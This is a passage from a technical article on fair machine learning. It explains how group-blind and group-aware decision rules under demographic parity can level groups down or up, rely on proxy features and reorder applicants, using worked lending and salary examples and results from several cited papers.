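Real applicant pools, with thousands of profiles, will seldom meet either condition. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Both groups can lose at a particular tolerance even when neither holds, because the result depends only on the decisions that change at that tolerance.

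### Opposite movement and reversals

The remaining possibility is that A's rate falls and B's rises, since A cannot gain while B loses without widening the gap. This always happens under an aware rule, except when one of the rates stays the same. Yang, Chang and Chen state in a short version of their paper, posted in March 2026, that this pattern also occurs under blind rules, but they leave its conditions to a fuller version. The order of ζ shows how the pattern can arise. The bank has to drop some advantaged-like profiles and admit some disadvantaged-like ones, and B has to have more members among those admitted than among those dropped.

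Suppose applicants in profile 3 of the long-shot pool had a 40% chance of repaying instead of 5%. Their ζ would be 0.083, between the values for profiles 2 and 1. The bank would then drop profile 2 and, if it needed to close more of the gap, start admitting randomly chosen people from profile 3.

| Tolerance δ | A selected | B selected | Changes from the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 70% | 20% | none |
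| 0.30 | 40% | 10% | refuses profile 2 |
| 0.225 | 42.5% | 20% | refuses profile 2, admits a quarter of profile 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | refuses profile 2, admits profile 3 |

B's lending rate first halves, then rises to two and a half times its original level. A regulator who tried a tolerance of 0.30 might conclude that parity hurts B and give up, although a stricter requirement would have helped. Yang, Chang and Chen prove that under the separation conditions a smaller δ only pushes both groups further in the same direction, and they warn that the direction can switch when those conditions don't hold.

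In an earlier paper, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) proved that tightening a fairness limit can leave both groups worse off and also raise the classifier's loss. They studied a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and did not give it the group label as an input. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Within some ranges, tightening the limit raises the loss without changing anyone's decision.

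Hu and Chen then tracked welfare in Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict high incomes. As the limit tightened, the welfare of men and women went up and down. They conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not choose an option if everyone prefers an available alternative.

Their classifier minimised a stand-in for the error rate on a finite sample and limited a stand-in for the fairness gap. Those approximations could have caused some of the harm. Yang, Chang and Chen's result is more troubling because leveling down can occur even when the bank has the best possible rule and limits the real gap.

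### The role of each group's distribution

In the long-shot pool, B loses because ten of its members are in profile 2. If those ten were in profile 4 instead, B would have 10, 0, 40 and 50 members in the four profiles, and the starting rates would be 70% for A and 10% for B. With δ = 0.30, the bank would again drop profile 2, lowering A's rate to 40%, but no member of B would lose a loan.

The chance of repaying for each profile is the same as before, and so is every decision. The only change is how B's members are spread across the profiles. B is no better off, because the ten people who moved would not have had loans to lose, so its final rate is 10% either way.

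Profile 2 now contains only members of A, so it reveals membership, and an aware bank would make the same decisions. If every profile contained members of only one group, P(S = 1 | x) would always be 0 or 1, there would be no masked candidates, and the blind rule would make the same decisions as the aware rule for everyone.

At the other extreme, if the features are independent of S, the groups already have equal selection rates, so requiring demographic parity changes nothing. Equal opportunity can still fail if men and women with the same features have different chances of repaying, because creditworthy men and creditworthy women can then be spread differently across the profiles. Leveling down requires features between these extremes, which give the bank some information about membership but leave some people masked.

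Hiding S can never make the best fair rule cheaper for the bank, because a bank that sees S can always ignore it. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a stronger result for inputs they call group-balanced, which roughly means that the algorithm that is best for each group serves that group better than the other. For such inputs, excluding group identity is strictly worse for every designer, whatever weight the designer puts on fairness and accuracy. Their result concerns error rates, so it doesn't show which group would get more loans.

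### What happens to precision

Both groups' precision can move in the same direction under a blind rule, but not under an aware one. In the long-shot pool, precision rises to 90% in both groups because the blind rule drops the selected people who were least likely to repay. In the near-miss pool, precision falls in both groups, and group B's drops from 93% to 61%.

Refusing people can lower precision, because the bank drops them in order of ζ, not η. In the pool where B has no members in profile 2, suppose the chance of repaying is 70% in profile 1 and 80% in profile 2. Profile 2 is so typical of A that its ν is 2, compared with 1.2 for profile 1. This gives profile 2 the lower ζ (0.15 against 0.167), so the bank drops the safer borrowers first, and A's precision falls from 74% to 70%.

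Yang, Chang and Chen's theorem on precision adds a condition about order to the separation conditions. When the bank only refuses people, a group's precision rises if its members with lower-ζ profiles are also less likely to repay, and falls if they are more likely to repay.

If the bank only adds people to those it already selects, and A and B members with the same profile have equal chances of repaying, precision must fall in both groups, because everyone added was below the original threshold and everyone already selected was above it. Precision can rise only if a profile's average misstates the chances of one of the groups. For example, the B members in a refused profile might be excellent borrowers, while the A members pull the profile's average down.

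### How far the theorems reach

Differences between groups within a profile can also change which group counts as advantaged. Suppose 60 members of A and 40 of B live in a city, the other 40 members of A and 60 of B live in the country, and c is again 0.5. In the city, members of A have a 45% chance of repaying and members of B have a 70% chance, for an average of 55%. In the country, the chances are 40% for A and 45% for B, for an average of 43%. An aware bank with no parity requirement would lend only to B's city residents, so B would be the advantaged group. A blind bank would lend to everyone in the city, which is 60% of A and 40% of B, so A would be the advantaged group.

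If the law then required exact demographic parity, the best blind rule would refuse all 200 applicants. Forty members of B with a 70% chance of repaying would lose their loans to achieve parity with a group whose members in the same city are less likely to repay. Comparing a blind rule with and without the requirement therefore answers a different question from comparing a blind rule with an aware one. Yang, Chang and Chen's theorems concern the first comparison.

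They also assume that the bank knows the true distribution of applicants. A small error in the bank's estimate can change which rule looks best. In the long-shot pool, exact parity means refusing everyone when the chance of repaying in profile 3 is 5%. If the bank estimated that chance at 11%, lending to half of each group would appear best.

Fairness measured on training data may also not hold for new applicants. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, trained a decision tree on the Adult data with Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit. The equal-opportunity gap was zero on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on new data. Their own toolkit chose thresholds on data held back from training, and the gap on new data was 1.1 points. These errors add to the effects in the theorems, which would remain with unlimited data.

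The theorems cover two groups defined by one attribute. Yang, Huang and Chang derive the blind rule for several attributes, but do not extend the results on leveling down to many groups. Under their rule, a small disadvantaged group could lose even while other disadvantaged groups gain, if its members have features like those of the advantaged group.

Counting every selection as a gain is also a simplification. In pretrial detention, a fall in both groups' target rates would mean that fewer harmless defendants in either group go to jail. A loan can help or hurt the borrower. If a default hurts as much as a successful loan helps, leveling up harms the 50 people admitted in the near-miss pool on average, because their chance of repaying is only 45%. The ten members of B who lose loans in the long-shot pool had a 55% chance of repaying, so on average they would have benefited from the loans.

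### The leveling-down critique

The leveling-down objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that less inequality is not desirable if it comes only from making the better-off worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to fair machine learning as a whole. They argue that most fairness methods only shrink gaps between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible, and that many do so by making groups worse off. They consider possible justifications, but find that researchers do not measure and report what is needed to support one.

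Their definition of leveling down is wider than the one Yang, Chang and Chen use, because it includes cases where the advantaged group falls and the disadvantaged group gains nothing. By that definition, the aware rule in the long-shot pool also levels down, since 20 members of A lose loans and no member of B gets one. The theorem that aware rules never lower both groups' target rates is therefore only a partial answer to the critique, because seeing S protects B from losing without ensuring that B gains.

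The two works largely agree on blind rules. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss "inexpressive" models, which cannot infer membership from their inputs. When such a model changes its decisions to close a gap, the groups may all fall or all rise. Yang, Chang and Chen give conditions under which this must happen, which also cover models that can infer membership fairly well. In the long-shot pool, for example, profile 2 is three times as common in A as in B, yet B still loses half its loans.

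Leveling down also happens in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used real ads to test Meta's system for evening out which groups see certain ads. The system raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Under the legal settlement behind the system, only differences between groups were measured, so a drop in the total number of people who saw the ads did not count against compliance.

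One remedy is to require equality and also forbid making any group worse off than it would be without the requirement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes such a combination. In the long-shot pool, it would stop the bank from halving B's loans. With δ = 0.30, the lowest-cost blind rule that met both demands would lend to 70% of A and 40% of B. However, it would have to include about 27 people from profile 3, of whom one or two would repay, and its cost would be 12.6 instead of 2.0. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to predictive performance. It considers only models in which no group can do better without another doing worse, and picks the fairest of those.

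Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates. Instead of limiting the gap, the law or policy would require that each group's rate reach some acceptable level. Under a blind rule with a minimum selection rate for B, the calculation that produced ν gives

select if η(x) > c − μP(S = 0 | x)/P(S = 0),

where μ is zero or positive. No threshold can rise, so nobody loses a selection, including B's masked candidates. The proposal shifts the cost to the decision-maker, and how much it costs depends again on who is close to the threshold. Raising B's rate to 50% would cost 1.9 in the near-miss pool and 16.9 in the long-shot pool.

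Mittelstadt and colleagues would do this with a separate adjustment for each group, which requires knowing or guessing membership. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit has an option for when S is missing at decision time. A second classifier estimates S, and the toolkit sets a threshold for each estimated group while checking the results against true membership. A masked member of B then gets the threshold for A. If the rule sets a minimum rate only for B, she misses the help but keeps any loan she would have received without the rule.

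Minimum rates also depend on the decision-maker being able to select more people. A lender may be able to, but a university with 1,000 places can't raise every group's admission rate unless it adds places or more applicants turn down their offers. If the number of selections is fixed, one group's selection rate can rise only if the other's falls. Demographic parity then can't lead to leveling up or leveling down, but masked candidates still lose places to other people.

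## Theory: reliance on proxies, broken rankings and lost accuracy

The best blind rule sets each profile's threshold using ν(x), which depends on an estimate of P(S = 1 | x), the chance that someone with that profile belongs to group 1. Lipton and colleagues conjectured that blind rules rely on such estimates, and in 2023 Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen proved it for yes-or-no decisions.

### How an irrelevant feature becomes useful

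Because the rule has to estimate membership, a feature that carries no information about repayment can still improve the rule. In the long-shot pool, profile 2 had 30 members of A and 10 of B. All 40 had a 55% chance of repaying, which was above the c of 0.5, but with a tolerance of 0.30 the best blind rule refused them all.

Suppose the bank now learns which of two music services each applicant uses. The choice is unrelated to repayment, but in profile 2, 25 members of A use the first service, and the other five use the second, along with all ten members of B. The bank can then refuse 20 of the 25 people on the first service and nobody else. The gap still falls to 0.30, and no member of B loses a loan. The requirement now costs the bank 1.0 instead of 2.0, the same as if it could see membership.

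Lipton and colleagues warn that using S only in training gives practitioners a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. But in this example, if a regulator banned the music data as an obvious proxy, ten members of B would lose their loans. If the data is allowed, 20 people lose loans because of the music service they use, while the other ten members of A in the profile, who are equally likely to repay, keep theirs.

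In the extreme case, the permitted features x reveal S completely, so S = g(x) for some function g. A designer who wants an aware rule f(x, s) can then reproduce it exactly by deploying f(x, g(x)). Lipton and colleagues argue that this copy should be no less legally suspect than the original. They note that US law on disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through a proxy, such as a literacy test for voters. They think complete encoding is unlikely in practice, but where it occurs, deleting S would not stop a decision-maker who intends to discriminate.

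### What blindness costs in accuracy

Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a blind rule and the best aware rule select the same share of each group, the blind rule is never more accurate, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

The proof compares the people that aware and blind rules select from each group. If a rule must select 40% of group A, it does best by taking the 40% most likely to be qualified. An aware rule can do this in both groups by setting a separate threshold for each. If a blind rule selects the same share of each group but different people, it must pass over some of these people for members of the same group who are less likely to be qualified.

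The pool in which profile 2 had no members of B illustrates the loss. Applicants in that pool had a 70% chance of repaying if they were in profile 1 and an 80% chance if they were in profile 2. With a tolerance of 0.30, the blind bank refused profile 2 and lent to 40 members of A in profile 1, of whom 28 would repay. An aware bank with the same lending rates would lend to all 30 members of A in profile 2 and ten in profile 1, of whom 31 would repay. The blind bank can't do this because all ten of B's borrowers are also in profile 1, and it can't tell them apart from the members of A.

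The theorem covers demographic parity with a tolerance, and limits on the ratio of two selection rates. It still holds if the rule must also select every member of the disadvantaged group it would have selected without the fairness requirement. Lipton and colleagues say their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity. For that criterion, there is still the simpler argument that a decision-maker who sees S can always ignore it.

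A fairness-accuracy frontier plots the lowest possible cost against the tolerance. The table gives points on both frontiers for the long-shot pool, with the chance of repaying in profile 3 raised to 40%.

| Tolerance δ | Cost of the requirement, blind rule | Cost of the requirement, aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.225 | 3.25 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

At exact parity, the blind bank lends to half of each group and pays 3.5 more than the aware bank. An aware bank that also lent to half of each group would pay 4.0, so 3.0 of the difference comes from the blind bank choosing the wrong people, which is the loss described by the theorem. The other 0.5 arises because the aware bank can lower its cost to 3.5 by lending to 40% of each group, which the blind bank can't do at that cost.

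At a tolerance of 0.30, the blind bank lends to 40% of A and 10% of B, and an aware bank with those rates would choose the same people. The blind bank loses more accuracy only because it has to refuse members of B along with members of A, so the theorem explains none of the difference.

"Accuracy" in these results means agreement with recorded outcomes. Lipton and colleagues point out that fairness research is usually motivated by the concern that past discrimination has distorted those records. Where it has, some of the measured loss in accuracy may not be real.

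### Predicting a number instead of yes or no

Many systems predict a number, such as a salary, and leave the decision for later. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) ask which blind predictions have the smallest average squared error under exact demographic parity. For numerical predictions, parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so equal shares of men and women have predicted salaries below any given amount.

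Earlier work had solved the aware version. The rule finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the predicted salary at that rank in each group, and averages the two, weighted by group size. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the prediction at the 30th percentile is $28,000 for women and $36,000 for men. Everyone at that rank then gets a prediction of $32,000. The order within each group stays the same, because the rule depends only on a person's rank in their group.

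A blind rule can't compute that rank because its inputs don't include the person's group. For two groups and under a mild continuity assumption, Divol and Gaucher prove that the best blind prediction depends on only two numbers. One is η(x), here the expected salary for the profile. The other is a membership score, Δ(x), which equals the ν(x) of demographic parity up to a constant factor.

The best rule in effect pairs profiles typical of one group with profiles typical of the other and gives both the same prediction. If the expected salaries are h₁ and h₂, and the scores have sizes d₁ and d₂, the shared prediction is

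y = (d₂h₁ + d₁h₂)/(d₁ + d₂).

Each prediction moves in proportion to the size of its score. Predictions for profiles that reveal more about group membership move further, because changing them closes more of the gap between groups per person affected.

A hypothetical firm employs 80 men and 80 women as managers or clerks. The 35 men and 5 women who are managers have an expected salary of $60,000, and the 45 men and 75 women who are clerks have an expected salary of $40,000. The managers' score is 1.5 and the clerks' is −0.5, so both receive the same prediction of $45,000. This lowers the prediction for managers by $15,000 and raises it for clerks by $5,000. Women's average prediction rises from $41,250 to $45,000, but the five women managers' predictions fall as much as the male managers' do, and the 45 male clerks' predictions rise.

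With only two profiles, exact parity requires the same prediction for everyone. A larger pool allows many different pairs, each with its own prediction, and the designer has to find the pairing with the smallest total error. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. The aware version has an explicit solution, but Divol and Gaucher find no general formula for the blind one, so a designer has to solve it numerically.

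### Broken rankings within a group

Divol and Gaucher also prove that any blind predictor that meets exact parity, not just the best one, cannot keep everyone in their original order. The result holds when the original predictions were unequal across groups and every profile has members of both groups.

To see why, suppose a blind rule kept the order, so that within each group a higher η(x) always meant a higher prediction. Because both groups share every profile, the same increasing relation would hold for men and women, and each prediction would correspond to only one value of η(x). If the predictions had the same distribution in both groups, η(x) would too, so there would have been no gap between the groups to close.

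This definition of order is strict, since it is also broken when two people with different expected outcomes get the same prediction. A firm that predicted $45,000 for everyone would break it without placing a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many people are ranked below weaker candidates, or by how much.

For yes-or-no decisions, Divol and Gaucher use a weaker condition called envy-freeness. A rule violates it if, because of the fairness requirement, one person loses a place while someone in the same group whom the original rule had refused gains one. When every profile has members of both groups, the best blind rule satisfies envy-freeness only if it either only adds selections or only removes them.

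This result changes how we should read the earlier findings on leveling. If A's selection rate falls and B's rises, as under an aware rule, a blind rule must have selected some profiles less often and others more often. In the long-shot pool with profile 3 at 40%, exact parity raised B's lending rate from 20% to 50%, but ten members of B with a 55% chance of repaying lost their loans while 40 members of B with a 40% chance gained them. An aware bank would never make that exchange, because its threshold for B can only fall.

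These comparisons rank people by η(x), the average chance of repaying among everyone who shares a profile. If members of A and B with the same profile have different chances of repaying, this ranking can be wrong even before anyone imposes parity.

### Refused under a lenient standard, accepted under a strict one

When a lender raises its standard, anyone it still accepts would normally have passed the more lenient standard too. Divol and Gaucher call this property nestedness. They prove that the best aware rules under exact demographic parity always have it, but that the best blind rules may not.

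This example uses an invented pool of 100 men and 100 women. The bank applies exact demographic parity under two standards. It breaks even on a borrower with a 40% chance of repaying under the lenient standard and a 70% chance under the strict one.

| Profile | Men | Women | Chance of repaying | Lenient standard (c = 0.4) | Strict standard (c = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 90% | lend | lend |
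| 2 | 22 | 2 | 75% | refuse | lend |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 65% | lend | refuse |
| 4 | 38 | 58 | 5% | refuse | refuse |

Under the strict standard, only profiles 1 and 2 clear 70%. They contain 32 men and 32 women, so the bank already has parity. Under the lenient standard, profile 3 also qualifies, which would give loans to 62 men and 42 women. The bank could close this 20-point gap by refusing profile 3, for a loss of 10.0, or profile 2, for a loss of 8.4. Refusing the 24 people in profile 2 closes the gap as much as refusing the 40 in profile 3 because profile 2 is so heavily male.

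The bank therefore refuses applicants with a 75% chance of repaying when it requires a 40% chance, but accepts the same applicants when it requires 70%. The stricter standard excludes the men in profile 3, so the bank no longer needs to refuse profile 2.

This matters for any organisation that wants to give each applicant one fair score and set the cutoff later. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the rules are nested, the best fair prediction can serve as that score, and applying any cutoff to it gives the best fair decision for that cutoff. If the rules aren't nested, the score gives a suboptimal decision for at least one cutoff. In that case, the bank should keep two numbers for each applicant, η(x) and Δ(x), and recalculate λ whenever the standard changes.

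Lipton and colleagues raise the related objection that building parity into a model during training distorts its predicted probabilities, so it is unclear what its output means. Keeping the two numbers separate avoids this, since η(x) remains an ordinary estimate of the outcome. It is not known how often real applicant pools fail to be nested, because Divol and Gaucher's examples are also artificial.

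### Why a best guess is not enough

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* gives counterexamples to two methods that guess each person's group from x and treat the guess as S. The first method equalises outcomes between the guessed groups. The second builds a fair aware rule and gives it the guess in place of the true label. A designer might try either method because the best blind rule itself estimates group membership.

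Equalising scores across guessed groups can leave the real groups unequal. In the counterexample, two equally large groups have scores between 0 and 1. In the first group, 80% of people score below 0.5 and the rest above 0.75. In the second, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75 and the rest above 0.75. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The best guess assigns everyone below 0.5 to the first group and everyone else to the second, and it is right for 90% of people. The correction that looks fairest for the guessed groups adds 0.3 to every score in the first and subtracts 0.2 from every score in the second. Both guessed groups then have the same spread of scores, from 0.3 to 0.8. In the real groups, however, 40% of the first and 60% of the second score below 0.55.

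The misclassified people, who are members of the first group with scores above 0.75, cause this gap. Their scores put them in the upper half of the guessed second group. This makes the guessed group look better off than the real second group, so the correction lowers everyone in the guessed group by too much.

Applying an aware rule to guessed group membership fails in a different way. Suppose the first group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the second group's from 0.5 to 1. With true membership, the aware rule raises the first group's scores and lowers most of the second's until both have the same distribution. But the best guess assigns everyone above 0.5 to the second group, so a member of the first group with a score of 0.8 gets 0.70 instead of 0.85. The groups' final distributions still differ, with 25% of the first group and 50% of the second scoring at least 0.625. The guess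 most harms masked candidates, the members of the lower-scoring group who had scored well.

Guessing a person's group also discards information, because it treats a 51% chance of membership like a 99% chance, whereas the score Δ(x) preserves the difference. If a designer has a noisy label at decision time, such as an unreliable record of someone's group, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* recommends adding it to x and calculating Δ from both. The blind rule then stays the same if the label is useless and becomes the aware rule if the label is perfect.

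### The method on real data

The paper turns this theory into an algorithm called FAUST. A designer first trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict group membership, and computes Δ for each person in a dataset that includes group labels. The algorithm then pairs profiles with positive and negative Δ, calculates their fair predictions, and trains a final model to reproduce those predictions from η and Δ. For each new applicant, the deployed system calculates how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, without requiring S.

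The researchers tested FAUST on records of 20,649 students at 163 US law schools, about 85% of them white. The task was to predict first-year grades, with white or non-white as the sensitive attribute. They also tested it on data from 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict the violent crime rate and the sensitive attribute was whether the largest racial group was white. The table compares methods that aim for exact parity, with the result of an unconstrained model set to 1. "Gap" measures the distance between the two groups' predictions.

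| Method | Law School: error | Law School: gap | Communities: error | Communities: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aware rule with the best guess of S | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Aware rules averaged by the probability of S | 1.02 | 0.46 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| FAUST, blind | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| FAUST, aware | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.64 | 0.13 |

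Guessing S narrowed the gap in both datasets but left a quarter to a half of it. The guessing methods have smaller errors than blind FAUST partly because they correct less, so their lower error is not an advantage at equal fairness. They did much worse on the Adult census data, where the task was to predict age and S was sex. The best guess left 85% of the gap and averaging by probability widened it by 10%, while blind FAUST left 7%.

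The last two rows of the table show how much hiding S increased the error. For law students, the blind rule's error was only two percentage points higher than that of the rule using S, about as much as results varied between random splits of the data. For the communities, parity raised the error by 64% with S and by 90% without it. This second result shows that hiding S can greatly reduce accuracy, but the data describe places rather than individual applicants, so we can't use them to estimate the loss in lending or hiring.

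### Spreading or concentrating a partial correction

Most decision-makers accept some remaining gap between groups, and for numerical predictions they have to choose how to measure it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* compares two penalties, and the choice between them determines whose predictions are corrected.

The squared Wasserstein distance measures how far predictions would have to move for the two distributions to match. Under this penalty, the difference between two paired predictions shrinks from h₁ − h₂ to

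(h₁ − h₂)/(1 + λ(d₁ + d₂)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Everyone with an informative profile moves part of the way. In the invented firm, λ = 0.5 would halve the $20,000 difference. Managers would get $52,500 and clerks $42,500, so the managers would still give up three times as much as each clerk gained.

Total variation distance instead measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap, however far apart the predictions are. Moving two predictions closer together achieves nothing unless they meet. The best rule therefore merges a pair completely if

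(h₁ − h₂)²/(d₁ + d₂) ≤ λ,

and otherwise leaves both predictions alone. A pair at $50,000 and $46,000 would merge long before the firm's managers and clerks did. People whose predictions were already close get full equality, while the widest differences survive untouched.

The paper links the Wasserstein penalty to egalitarianism, because that penalty spreads the burden across the population. It links total variation to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The second label is generous, because the total variation penalty doesn't measure whether anyone has enough, and the people it leaves out may be those with the lowest predictions. In the tests on real data, the Wasserstein version gave better trade-offs, even when the researchers measured the gap by total variation.

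Yes-or-no decisions offer less choice in how to spread the correction, since a bank can't partly approve a loan application. The correction then falls entirely on the applicants whose outcomes it reverses, unless the bank uses a lottery.

### The added cost of limited data

All of these rules need estimates of η(x) and P(S = 1 | x). *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* requires a stronger guarantee than a gap that disappears as the data grow. With a fixed number of records and any distribution of applicants, the true gap must stay within the tolerance with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

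Such a guarantee requires a safety margin. Suppose a bank tests a rule on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects about half of each. The typical sampling error in the gap between their selection rates is 2.2 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points, the bank needs a measured gap of about 1 point or less. Equal opportunity counts only qualified people. If there are 200 of them in each group, the typical error rises to 5 points, so even a measured gap of zero would not be enough.

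The paper measures the accuracy lost to this guarantee by excess risk, the amount by which a fitted rule's expected error exceeds that of the best possible rule with the same tolerance. It finds that hiding S unavoidably raises this risk, because the blind rule also makes mistakes in predicting membership. If the tolerance is too strict, the excess risk of a blind rule may approach a constant, which leaves the rule with no useful predictive power. A designer who can't verify a better rule may have to make decisions more random.

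Experiments with FAUST on artificial data show a similar failure. When features contained almost no information about S, the blind method gave nearly everyone the same prediction, and its error rose sharply. There was almost nothing to correct, because groups with nearly identical features already have nearly equal predictions. The method relied on estimates of Δ that were close to zero, where small errors matter most. A designer should therefore measure the gap between the groups' predictions before trying to remove it.

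In some cases, results improved quickly with more data. On the communities dataset, which has 128 features, results were poor with only 100 training communities, but with 500 the method came close to its results on the full training set of about 1,600.

### The case for hiding membership

The results so far assume a decision-maker who accepts the parity requirement and tries to meet it with the least loss of accuracy. Hiding S only takes options away from this decision-maker. But many decision-makers face no parity requirement and care only about accuracy or profit, and a ban on using S may be intended to take options away from them.

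In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu argue against excluding group identity when the inputs are group-balanced, but they also recognise that excluding it can help when a regulator controls which inputs a lender uses but not the rule the lender builds from them. If the lender cares only about accuracy, withholding group identity can bring the outcome closer to what the regulator wants.

In the earlier example of city and country applicants, with no parity requirement, a bank that saw group membership lent only to B's city residents, while a blind bank lent to everyone in the city. Hiding membership therefore cuts the gap from 40 points in B's favour to 20 in A's. B's borrowers keep their loans, and 60 members of A gain loans although their 45% chance of repaying is below the bank's threshold of 50%. These extra loans cost the bank 3.0.

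Lipton and colleagues prefer to let the rule use S openly. They suggest that policymakers can see and debate a separate threshold for each group, whereas the tuning parameters of a blind method are harder to relate to effects on people. This argument is strongest where someone is willing and able to supervise the thresholds. A regulator who can only check a list of inputs may reasonably prefer a ban on using S.

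The ban restrains a profit-seeking lender only if the other features leave group membership uncertain. If the bank in the example also recorded a feature that distinguished A from B among city residents, it could refuse the 60 members of A without using S, and the gap would return to 40 points.

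## Controlled tests: rules trained with the attribute and deployed without it

To test how a blind rule uses the features it can see, researchers can train it on records that include S, hide S at deployment, and compare its decisions with those of a rule that reads S or one with no fairness requirement. The training method matters because methods designed to achieve the same parity can change decisions for different people.

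### Four training methods

Zafar and colleagues proposed an influential method in 2017. Their rule gives each applicant a score d(x) and selects everyone who scores above zero. During training, the designer limits the covariance between the score and S:

|(1/N) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ κ.

Here N is the number of training records, S̄ is the share of them with S = 1, and κ is the limit on the covariance. With two groups, the covariance equals S̄(1 − S̄) times the difference between the groups' average scores, so a small κ keeps those averages close. The method uses scores instead of selection rates because rates are awkward to optimise. Lipton and colleagues note that a rate changes only when somebody crosses the threshold.

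Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. If three men score 1, 1 and −2, and three women score 2, −1 and −1, both groups average zero, but the rule selects two men and one woman.

Agarwal and colleagues (2018) turn fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some records count more than others. For example, with c = 0.6 and no fairness requirement, selecting a past borrower is worth 0.4 if the person repaid and −0.6 if not. With equally large groups and λ = 0.05, requiring demographic parity subtracts 0.1 from the value of selecting a man and adds 0.1 to the value of selecting a woman.

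| Training record | Value of selecting | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 0.3 | select | 0.3 |
| Woman who repaid | 0.5 | select | 0.5 |
| Man who defaulted | −0.7 | refuse | 0.7 |
| Woman who defaulted | −0.5 | refuse | 0.5 |

A standard learning algorithm then fits these weighted records using x alone. Among people who share a profile, the values average η(x) − c − λν(x), so a flexible enough algorithm finds the best blind rule without a separate model of group membership. The designer measures the gap, adjusts λ and fits again. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, describe the procedure as a two-player game that ends in a randomised collection of rules. Two applicants with identical features have the same probability of each decision but can receive different ones.

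Xian and Zhao's own method does not change the original model. It uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict group membership from x. An optimisation step then finds a weight for each combination of group and decision. The deployed rule adds the weighted group probabilities to each decision's expected error and picks the decision with the lowest total. For a yes-or-no decision under demographic parity, this rule is again "select if η(x) > c + λν(x)".

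The parity guarantee depends on the membership model. Among applicants with an estimated 80% chance of being men, about 80% must be men, and this must also hold among applicants with the same predicted outcome. Errors in the outcome model reduce accuracy rather than parity, and they reduce it more when the tolerance is strict. In theory, adjusting a finished model can do worse than building parity into training, but Xian and Zhao cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which adjusting afterwards gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on real data.

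All three methods close the gap by exploiting proxies. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) introduced "train then mask" in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* to try to remove proxy effects. The designer trains a model on all the features and S, then sets S to the same value for everybody, for instance by treating every applicant as a woman. Finally, the designer shifts the threshold to wherever accuracy is highest on held-out data.

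Keeping S in training can help remove past discrimination from a blind rule. Suppose past employers marked women down for being women. A model trained without S can reproduce part of that penalty by marking down long hair. If S is included, the model can attach the penalty to S itself, and setting S to the same value for everyone then removes it.

### What masking does to rankings and rates

Train then mask preserves within-group order if the model combines the other features into a single number the same way for both groups and a higher number always gives a higher score. Linear models satisfy this condition, but neural networks generally don't. Ghili and colleagues tested the method with a linear model on the Adult census data, where "selected" means the model predicts an income above $50,000. They also counted how often each method ranked two people of the same sex in the opposite order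 from an unconstrained model that takes S as an input.

| Method | Accuracy | Women selected | Men selected | Same-sex pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, reads S | 82.5% | 7.8% | 24.8% | – |
| S deleted before training | 82.4% | 8.0% | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| Train then mask | 82.3% | 9.6% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Massaging | 80.7% | 18.3% | 23.6% | 10.9% |

Massaging, an older method by Kamiran and Calders, changes the training labels of the most promising refused members of the disadvantaged group to selected, and those of the least promising selected members of the other group to refused. Here it more than doubled the women's selection rate and barely changed the men's, but it reversed the order of about one in nine same-sex pairs. Many of those reversals would not change a decision, since both people may be far below the threshold.

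Masking halved the gap, mostly by selecting fewer men. Women's selection rate rose by less than two percentage points. With a neural network, the method lost its guarantee and reversed 5.8% of pairs, fewer than the 8.3% reversed by deleting S.

Masking and parity can have opposite effects on the gap between groups. In an invented example from Ghili and colleagues, a college admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B. One rejected member of A has the same test score and activities as an admitted member of B, so the college seems to discriminate against A even though A has the higher admission rate. A parity requirement would lower A's admission rate, while train then mask would remove the penalty against A and widen its lead.

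### Hair length

The hair-length example from the background section shows what the covariance method does when it has only one proxy. Lipton and colleagues generated 2,000 applicants, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. In the past hiring data, the chance of being hired rose steeply with work experience, from 50% at 10.2 years to 99% at 12. Hair length averaged 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men, on a scale that ended at 35.

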